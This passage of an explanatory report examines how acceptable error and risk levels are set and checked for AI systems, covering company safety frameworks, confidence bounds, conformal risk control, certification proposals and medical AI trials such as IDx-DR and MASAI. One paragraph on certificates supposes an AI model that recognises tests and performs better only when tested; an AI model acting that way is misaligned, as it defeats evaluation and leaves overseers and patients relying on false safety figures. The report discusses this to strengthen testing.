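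A company can derive a capability threshold from the amount of risk it will accept. Suppose it will accept at most a one-in-10,000 increase in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and it expects five groups a year to attempt one. Its model can then raise each group's chance of success by no more than about one in 50,000. No experiment could measure such a small change, so the company asks experts which capability would have roughly that effect and uses their answer as the threshold. If the number of groups rose to 50, the company would have to allow only a tenth of the increase per group and choose a stricter capability threshold. If it had never stated the risk it would accept, it would have no clear reason to revise the threshold.

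Koessler and colleagues recommend setting risk thresholds first, using them to choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They don't want risk estimates to decide releases directly yet, because the estimates are very unreliable and companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. Setting a risk threshold requires difficult judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty, which they see as a reason to start early.

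Companies have mostly not followed the first step. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 developers published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases like "may consider" lowered the score. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

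Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies' commitments on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The scores for defining a risk tolerance were even lower. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. The table compares four of the frameworks.

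| Company | What the framework specifies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | An acceptable probability |
| OpenAI | Severe harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An acceptable probability |
| xAI | For misuse: over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | An acceptable probability, and any tolerance for losing control of a model |
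| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | A definition of these terms, and acceptance criteria for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend |

None of the 12 companies combined a severity with a probability, so their statements are not tolerances. A framework that aims to prevent thousands of deaths could be consistent with accepting a one-in-100 chance of them each year, or only one in a million. No company set a measurable limit on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail, such as the share of bypass attempts that may succeed. Such a limit would be the closest equivalent to an ordinary error tolerance. The companies also did not document how they set their tolerances, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside or public input.

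OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them consider competitors' behaviour. Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, since its own model would then add little risk. This is reasonable for one company considering one release, but if every company reasons this way, one careless competitor can lower the standard for all of them. A series of non-inferiority trials can similarly reduce quality by a few points at a time.

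These scores measure written commitments, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation despite committing to share evaluation results. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even one that is far too lax. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. The low scores on risk tolerance mean that outsiders cannot tell how much risk companies accept, but they don't prove that companies accept a lot. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

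Laws now refer to these frameworks, but they let the developer set the acceptable level of risk. Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that explains how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code calls for them to define measurable tiers of risk, normally based on capabilities, and not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. The company still proposes and justifies the tiers. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The fines make these promises more credible, but they may also encourage vague ones, since a company is less likely to violate a commitment that has no number in it.

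### Public bodies set the level in older industries

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that public agencies commonly define acceptable risk in those industries. The agencies weigh a technology's benefits against its possible harm, and companies then have to show that their products are safe enough.

| Field | Who sets the acceptable level | Who checks |
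|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Public regulators | The regulator, usually from early in development |
| Nuclear power | Public regulators | Government and independent inspectors, repeatedly |
| Medicines | Public regulators | The regulator, before and after approval |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The provider | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body, with public authorities able to step in later |
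| Frontier AI | The developer | Mostly the developer |

Some AI systems already fall under an older regulator, so the line between AI and other industries is less sharp than the table suggests. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether AI medical devices may be sold. Armed forces, by contrast, generally review their own weapons. Regulators also get involved at different times. The National Academies say the FAA usually works with aircraft makers early in the development of a safety system, whereas the US road safety regulator more often comes in near the end. The National Academies want makers of safety-critical systems that use machine learning to demonstrate safety before wide use, instead of relying on investigations after accidents.

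Public regulators can't be relied on to set the correct limit. The French limit on damage to a reactor's core is ten times as strict as the American one, and aviation's one-in-a-billion limit depends on an arbitrary guess about how many things can go wrong. But these regulators could start from accident records and revise their rules as they learned. Some possible harms from frontier AI are too large or irreversible to let happen and learn from, so an AI regulator would have to choose a limit on much weaker evidence than the FAA had.

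### Who should decide?

Developers know their systems best and can change a threshold quickly when they discover a new weakness. But they earn money from a release, while other people suffer most of the harm if it goes wrong, and a careful company may lose customers to a less careful one. These are strong reasons not to leave the limit entirely to developers, even if every company means well.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds. A regulator can apply the same limit to every company, and it answers to an elected government. But it depends on developers for much of its information and may be slow to respond to a new kind of model. Its experts also have no special authority on values. A statistician can work out how many melanomas a model will miss, but knows no better than a patient how many false alarms are worth accepting to find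 one more.

Patients can answer that question without understanding the software. For example, a hospital choosing between the hypothetical models A and C could ask a panel of patients whether each extra detection by C is worth about 32 false alarms. The panel could include people who have had a late diagnosis and people who have had an unnecessary biopsy.

Public deliberation has its own problems. The panel's answer depends on who is on it, and a majority might accept a model that fails a small group. The people affected by an AI system may also be hard to identify in advance, as with a model that could help someone attack a city. A panel that sees only the final figures will not know that the developer counted disputed lesions as benign, the kind of hidden choice that worried Douglas. The National Academies suggest oversight that could reveal such choices. Bodies similar to the boards that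 review experiments on human subjects would examine plans before a system is in use.

In a workable division of responsibility, developers and independent testers would estimate the errors, the people affected would advise on how much each error matters, and a regulator would set the limit and take responsibility for it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a similar separation for certifying AI systems, in which the tolerated failure rate has to come from outside the developer, through public deliberation. Where regulators do not yet know enough to set a limit, as with most frontier risks, they could require each company to publish the probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. Others could then challenge those figures and would notice if the company later relaxed them.

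## How can anyone tell whether a tolerance has been met?

Nobody can observe a model's true error rate. A hospital sees only the model's errors on the test cases, and other cases would have given a different error rate.

Suppose the hospital requires 95% sensitivity, and a model detects 96 of the 100 melanomas in its test. The 96% estimate is above the threshold, but a model with a true sensitivity of 92% would do at least this well about 9% of the time. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence bound. The 95% lower bound is about 91%, because a model with a true sensitivity below that would have had less than a 5% chance of detecting 96 or more.

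The hospital can require the estimate to reach 95%, or it can require the lower bound to reach 95%. The table shows how often two models, one slightly too weak and one good enough, would pass under each rule.

| What must reach 95% | Melanomas in the test | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 94% | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 100 | 44% | 92% |
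| Lower bound | 100 | 2% | 19% |
| Estimate | 1,000 | 10% | over 99% |
| Lower bound | 1,000 | 0.1% | 94% |

With 100 melanomas, neither rule works well. If the hospital looks only at the estimate, it accepts the weak model almost half the time, and a developer who can repeat the test on five fresh sets of patients has a 94% chance of passing at least once. If it looks at the lower bound, it rejects the good model four times out of five. The risk from a small test therefore falls on patients under the first rule and on the developer under the second. The second rule also gives the developer a reason to run a bigger test, though when 3% of lesions are melanomas, finding 1,000 melanomas requires testing about 33,000 lesions. Designers of medical device trials, such as the one for the eye-screening system IDx-DR, have to make the same choice.

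The early version of DERM detected 133 of 140 melanomas in Birmingham, exactly 95.0%. That meets a 95% target if the rule uses the observed rate, but not if it uses the lower confidence bound, which is about 91%. The later figure of 97% of 1,889 melanomas has a lower bound of about 96%, so it meets the target under either rule.

### The rule of three

A test with no failures at all is easy to misread as proof of safety. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

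(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a hospital that has seen no failures in 3,000 cases can be 95% confident only that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. The rule assumes that someone would have noticed every failure, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If the researchers would have caught only half the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of cases.

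Aviation regulators limit each catastrophic failure condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours, a figure they derived from accident rates. To demonstrate this by testing, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 340 years, and a single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

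In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined two ways around this for NASA. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they analyzed, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and the last bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

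The other option is to test faster than real time, which helps only if the system acts rarely. If a program receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take 16 days. Flight control software receives about ten inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed would save no time. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which for a skin lesion can require a biopsy.

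Automated driving shows that a tolerance is harder to check when the failure is rare. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers 4.06. That is about 64 crashes where people would have had 203, a difference far too large to be luck. Deaths are much rarer than crashes. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. Even with no deaths, that distance would be slightly too short, and the software changed during those miles.

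Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that automated cars were safe enough. One objection is that engineers never start from total ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that test miles should add to the confidence that careful design has already justified. But the researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

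For rare and severe failures, a regulator needs evidence besides a test score. A company that has tested an AI system 10,000 times without a catastrophe can say that the rate is probably below one in 3,300, but it has no statistical basis for saying one in a billion. Aircraft makers can analyze a design and show that no single fault will bring the plane down. This is harder with machine learning. The National Academies report that methods for mathematically proving a network's behaviour don't scale to large networks, so engineers depend on testing. They can still limit the harm one error can do, for example by adding a conventional backup system or releasing the product to a few users first.

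### Conformal risk control

The methods so far test a finished system. Conformal risk control instead adjusts a system until it meets a tolerance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, demonstrated it on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the software marks the pixels above a threshold. The procedure has four steps:

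1. Collect a calibration set of n labeled images that played no part in training.
2. Choose a loss between 0 and 1, here the share of a polyp's pixels that the software misses, and a tolerance α for its average.
3. Calculate the average loss on the calibration set, R, at each possible threshold. Lowering the threshold marks more pixels, so R can only fall or stay the same.
4. Use the highest threshold at which (n × R + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than α.

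The "+ 1" in the last step stands for an extra image with the worst possible loss. With 1,000 images and an α of 10%, the average loss on the calibration set has to be 9.91% or less. The expected loss on the next image is then at most 10%, however good or bad the model is and whatever the images look like.

The proof starts with a case where the next image is already in the pile with the other 1,000, and someone picks a threshold at which the average loss across all 1,001 is at most 10%. If the next image is equally likely to be any of them, its expected loss is also at most 10%. In practice, the next image's loss is unknown, so the procedure uses the worst possible value, which makes its threshold at least as cautious.

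Angelopoulos and colleagues randomly split their images 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

That spread matters because the guarantee covers only the average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, and a hospital has only one. Lou and Luo (2026) point out in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* that any single set may produce a threshold whose true risk is above α. A stricter guarantee also limits how often this happens. With an α of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, for example, no more than one calibration set in 20 would lead to a true risk above 10%. A hospital that will calibrate once and then treat thousands of patients has good reason to want the stricter guarantee.

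The method also can't make a poor model useful. If the model barely recognizes polyps, the software will meet the tolerance by marking most of the image. And a very small tolerance needs a very large calibration set. Even with no losses in that set, step 4 requires 1 / (n + 1) to be no more than α, so an α of one in a billion needs about a billion labeled cases.

Finally, the loss must never rise as the software becomes more cautious. The share of missed pixels meets this condition, but a loss that also counts false alarms does not, and the guarantee can then fail badly. One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to losses that can go up as well as down and to systems with several settings.

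### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The proof assumes that the next case is equally likely to be any of the cases in the pile. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. The assumption fails if the hospital calibrates on adults and then treats children or uses a different camera.

A small change in the data after calibration can raise the error rate only slightly. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which limits how often a language model wrongly flags legitimate emails, shows that if the new emails differ from the calibration emails by ε, the error rate can rise from α to at most α + ε. Here ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any event. With a tolerance of 5% and an ε of 3%, the error rate could reach 8%, but ε is usually unknown in practice.

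A hospital that knows how its patients have changed can reweight the calibration cases. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 cases come from people under 60, but half of its future patients will be older. The hospital would count each older case nine times as heavily as each younger one. This corrects the average but makes it less certain, because 100 cases now carry half the weight. By the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each case, the 1,000 cases are equivalent to only 360 equally weighted ones.

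The original guarantee required exact weights, but a hospital has to estimate them. Lou and Luo bound the extra risk this causes. The main term in their bound is the error in the weights multiplied by how much the loss varies between kinds of patient, so a wrong estimate of patients' ages does little harm if the software works equally well at every age. In their experiments, methods that did not correct for a shift missed their target more often as the calibration set grew, because more data made their estimates more precise, but for the wrong population.

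Their bound has another part that no weighting can remove. The link between images and diagnoses may itself have changed, for instance if a new treatment alters how melanomas look. Lou and Luo caution that the absence of an alarm is not evidence of safety, because nobody can measure such a change without labeled cases from the new population.

Some systems cause the shift in data themselves. A lender whose model rejects a type of applicant stops learning whether such people repay, so each update of the model changes the data for the next one. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, reweight past cases to account for this sequence of updates. They then add a safety margin to each setting's estimated risk, large enough to cover the worst underestimate among all the settings they are considering, and use only settings whose total stays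 below the tolerance. The method kept risk within the target in tests that included question answering and filtering medical claims. But its guarantee holds only in the limit as data accumulate, and assumes the operator has a safe policy to fall back on.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Conformal risk control takes the error limit, α, as given. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl connect the choice of a limit to a test a regulator could enforce.

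In stage one, a public authority sets and publishes δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, which here means the domain of use. This domain is the range of variation, such as sensor noise or different phrasings of a question, within which the system must keep giving the right answer.

In stage two, the developer or an outside body tests the system with two statistical tools that Levy helped develop, RoMA and gRoMA. Neither needs access to the model's internals. RoMA takes one image that the model classifies correctly and makes many randomly altered copies, all within ε. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample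 of images, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality. The system gets its certificate only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ.

The bell curve lets RoMA estimate the rate of failures that don't appear in its sample. Suppose the wrong-answer scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system fails at 0.50. A failure is then six standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in a billion times on a bell curve. But suppose one altered image in 100,000 triggers an unrelated fault. A sample of 5,000 copies would miss the fault 95% of the time, and the scores would still fit a bell curve. The true failure rate would be about 10,000 times the estimate.

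Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency braking system that must recognize pedestrians. They borrow aviation's δ of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three hazards, which are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in an aging sensor. They weight each hazard's failure probability by how often cars encounter that hazard. The figures below are invented.

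| Hazard | Share of driving time | Permitted failures per hour of exposure | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 4 in a billion | 0.2 in a billion |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 300 in a billion | 0.3 in a billion |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.5 in a billion | 0.5 in a billion |

The tester would then run gRoMA on images of pedestrians. If the system failed, the developer could identify the hazard responsible, retrain the model on, for example, images with glare from certain angles, and test it again.

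The case study describes these steps but reports no measured failure rate, and Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept. Probably no system could pass, because Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. The procedure also starts from images that the model already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian whom the model misses in perfect conditions would not count against it.

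The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from easier problems. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with about 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That accuracy is good enough to check a tolerance of 5%, but it is almost no evidence that RoMA can check a tolerance of one in a billion.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several limits. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, in which case the tool would certify an unsafe system. Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that the tool may also reject safe systems. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, fairness or any input outside ε, and an authority that defines ε badly will certify the wrong thing. Scores from language models often fail the test for normality when the alterations are typing errors. In one such comparison, RoMA's estimates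 were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but without normality there is no formal guarantee. The tester must then narrow the domain or check every possible input, which is rarely feasible.

The proposal is more convincing for ordinary tolerances. If δ is 1% and the measured failure rate is 0.5%, the test needs about 92,000 images by the same inequality. Setting the limit before testing is useful at any δ, since the developer can't choose the limit after seeing the score, and anyone can repeat the test and prove the certificate wrong.

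### What breaks a certificate after release

A certificate covers a particular system used under particular conditions, and both can change after release. Levy and Perl propose that the software detect conditions outside the certified domain and switch to a safe manoeuvre. But the National Academies warn that a detector built with machine learning will also make mistakes, and may fail to recognize fog.

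Changes in who uses the system are harder to spot than fog. The National Academies describe medical imaging software that developers train at a university hospital and then install in one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. The new hospital will learn about false alarms quickly, when biopsies find no cancer, but it will learn about missed cancers slowly, because patients whom the software clears don't normally get a biopsy. If sensitivity fell from 96% to 92%, misses would rise from about six to 12 in every 5,000 lesions, and some would take years to surface. *ConformalGuard* notes that monitoring can give a warning but can't restore the guarantee. The hospital needs newly labeled cases to do that.

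A system certified as meeting a tolerance for the whole population may still exceed it for a small group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which concerns language models that operate other software, shows that an overall limit of α allows a group's error rate to be as high as α divided by the group's share of cases. With a 5% limit, the error rate could be 50% for a group with a tenth of the cases and 100% for a group with a twentieth. Calibrating each group separately solves this but takes a lot of data. To show 95% sensitivity with 95% confidence, a model has to detect 59 melanomas out of 59. If a group makes up 2% of patients and 3% of its lesions are melanomas, finding 59 melanomas in that group would take nearly 100,000 lesions from the whole population.

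Updates cause a different problem, since the certificate covers only the version that was tested. Levy and Perl require a new test after any material change. For language models, changing the prompt may be enough to require one. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), which sets limits on errors in a model's reasoning, found that a threshold calibrated on one kind of mathematics problem could fail badly on another. Retesting costs little if the tester can reuse the old cases, but a developer who sees the results each time will gradually fit the system to those cases. A regulator can prevent this by keeping the cases secret and replacing some of them for every test.

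The most serious case is a system that can detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. An AI model could do something similar without being programmed to, if it picks up on signs that a task is artificial. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of test cases as tests and makes no errors on them, but fails in 10% of all other cases. Its measured failure rate will be 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate in real use. A larger test would make the tester more confident in the wrong number, as with the methods that ignored a shift in Lou and Luo's experiments. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by drawing cases from real use, and can compare the results with a sample of the system's ordinary work. If the system does clearly better in the test, the tester should not rely on the score.

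## What tolerances do medical AI devices have to meet?

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could make a diagnosis without a doctor checking it. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary doctor's office can photograph a patient's eyes and learn within seconds whether to refer the patient to a specialist.

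The evidence came from a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these for "more than mild" retinopathy, the level at which guidelines recommend considering treatment. IDx, the company behind the software, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder. As a safeguard, an outside firm held the software and the results until the trial was over, and the readers never saw the software's answers.

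For 819 people, there was both a grade from the readers and an answer from the software.

| | Readers found disease | Readers found no disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR flagged | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR cleared | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). These estimates come from a statistical model and differ slightly from the raw figures of 87.4% and 89.5%. The specificity includes a correction because the researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases.

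### The 85% target and the 75% floor

Abràmoff and colleagues state that IDx-DR exceeded its endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the device's true sensitivity is above 85%. The statistical test used lower thresholds for both measures.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Floor that the trial had to rule out (null hypothesis) | 75% | 77.5% |
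| Target (alternative hypothesis) | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

To succeed, the trial had to reject both null hypotheses, which meant that the lower confidence bounds had to be above 75% and 77.5%. The targets are the performance the researchers planned for, which they needed in order to calculate how many patients to enroll. They calculated that with 149 people with the disease and 682 without it, software that met the targets would have at least an 85% chance of passing.

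Abràmoff and colleagues say that the targets reflected "pre-specified regulatory requirements" as well as expected enrollment, and that the company had discussed them with the FDA. The FDA calls them "performance thresholds" in its decision summary, which is available on Innolitics, a database of device records. Neither the paper nor the summary explains why the sensitivity target was 85% instead of 80% or 90%.

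By a standard binomial calculation, the software had to detect about 161 of the 198 cases to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. It had to detect 169 for its estimated sensitivity to exceed 85%, and about 179 to show with the same confidence that its true sensitivity was above 85%. IDx-DR detected 173. It matters which number people mean by the threshold, because software with a true sensitivity of 80% would have had about a 36% chance of detecting at least 161 cases but only a 3% chance of detecting at least 169. The distinction doesn't matter for specificity, because even the lower bound of 88.3% is well above the target.

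The choice between the floor and the target also matters when data are missing. The readers had no complete grade for 40 of the 892 people who finished the trial. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%. That would still have been above the floor, but the whole interval would have been below the target.

### What the 25 missed cases mean

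IDx-DR cleared 581 people, and 25 of them, or about one in 23, had more than mild retinopathy. Most of those 25 were not in immediate danger. The readers found sight-threatening disease in the photographs of 38 people, and the software flagged 37 of them, including all 16 with the most advanced form. It was weaker at detecting swelling at the center of the retina, missing three of the 19 people in whom a separate type of scan found it.

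The FDA gave several reasons for tolerating misses. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can find what an earlier one missed. Patients should also continue to see an eye doctor for other conditions, and the doctor will find some of the missed cases. The agency considered false alarms even less serious, because they lead to an exam that patients should have every year anyway.

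These arguments depend on patients coming back, but the case for IDx-DR is that many of them don't. Someone who hears that the software found nothing may feel less need for an eye exam. Repeating the test soon afterwards would probably not help, because the result rarely changes. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and for 23 of them the software produced the same result every time. A screening a year later is more useful because the disease may have become easier to see. The label therefore matters almost as much as the sensitivity figure, and the FDA requires it to include a warning to doctors that follow-up care is critical.

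### Comparing IDx-DR with eye specialists

Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. IDx-DR detected 87% in its trial, but no ophthalmologist examined the people in that trial for comparison. The earlier studies had different patients, and at least two date from 1993 and 2004. Abràmoff and colleagues also don't give the doctors' specificity, which matters because a doctor who refers only obvious cases will have a low sensitivity but very few false alarms. The studies suggest that specialists miss many cases, but not that IDx-DR would outperform a specialist today.

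A clinic deciding whether to install IDx-DR also needs to know how many patients would otherwise see a specialist. Suppose 50 of every 100 people with the disease have an eye exam, and the doctor detects the disease in 73% of them, or about 37 people. If IDx-DR detects 87% of cases, it would find as many by screening 42 of the 100.

Sensitivity also depends on what counts as the right answer. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the tougher reference standard in the trial, where the readers' images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same photographs the software analyzed, so they could not see disease outside the frame. A 95% threshold on the laboratory data would have been easier to meet than an 85% threshold in the trial.

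### A tolerance relative to current care

Breast screening has an established service to compare AI with. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary. Transpara, an AI program, gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores and, for riskier exams, marks on suspicious areas.

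The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Their rate is also a better test of harm than the number of cancers detected, because extra detections can include tumors that would never have caused illness.

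*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes a trial whose non-inferiority margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The researchers chose this margin by considering both the number of interval cancers and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover almost 106,000 women.

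| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI passed. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute range as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000 women.

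Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That is the best estimate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues say their trial was too small to show superiority, and an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also describes the reduction as nonsignificant. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). All of this evidence comes from one AI program, one brand of mammography machine and one round of screening.

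The trial's margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, which at the standard group's rate would be about 14 extra cases per 40,000 women. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that AI saved 36,886 readings in a group of about 40,000, a reduction of 44%. The margin therefore allowed up to one extra interval cancer for roughly every 2,600 readings saved, or about 52 hours of a radiologist's time at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues consider typical. A country with a severe shortage of radiologists might accept this trade even if one with plenty did not.

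MASAI also had a fixed limit. The researchers could have stopped the trial early if AI-supported screening had found only three cancers per 1,000 women. Ordinary screening found about five, so a rate of three would have meant missing two in every five of the cancers it normally detects. A rate just above the limit would still have been unacceptable for a screening service. AI-supported screening found 6.1 per 1,000.

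A sensitivity threshold set for one disease can't simply be applied to another. Sweden's standard double reading, with a sensitivity of 73.8%, would have failed IDx-DR's 85% target. Radiologists could reach a higher sensitivity by recalling many more women, but in a population where few have cancer, most of the extra recalls would be false alarms. A relative tolerance avoids this problem by using the existing service's performance as the baseline. This wasn't practical for IDx-DR because most primary care offices had no retinal screening to compare it with.

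Trials like MASAI are also slow. The last women joined in December 2022, and the final results came out in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, the one used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers screening detected, up from 87.1%. But for interval cancers the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A hospital that installs the update can't assume it will improve on the outcome MASAI measured.

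### How the FDA handles later versions

IDx-DR was a new kind of device, so the FDA had to create a category for it. The rules for that category set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, but manufacturers have to measure both, give confidence intervals and test the software under realistic conditions. A later device can enter the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale (the predicate).

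IDx-DR itself went through this process in 2022. Version 2.3 had a new component for deciding whether photographs were good enough to analyze. Its makers ran it on the images from the original trial and compared it with version 2.0. The FDA's summary, also on Innolitics, gives these results:

| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received a result | 819 of 850 | 809 of 850 |
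| Detected cases, among patients with a result | 173 of 198 | 171 of 195 |
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Sensitivity if every missing result counts as an error | 85.2% | 84.2% |

Version 2.3 has the higher sensitivity even though it detected two fewer people with the disease, because it gave no result for three more of them and the usual calculation leaves such people out. Counting them as errors is harsh, since doctors are supposed to retest or refer anyone without a result. But software can improve its score by giving no result in difficult cases, so a tolerance for errors also needs a limit on missing results.

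The FDA accepted the two versions as equivalent. Its summary gives no non-inferiority margin, so outsiders can't tell how much worse version 2.3 could have been and still passed. Reusing the old images let the company avoid a new trial but risked fitting the software to familiar test cases.

### Change plans

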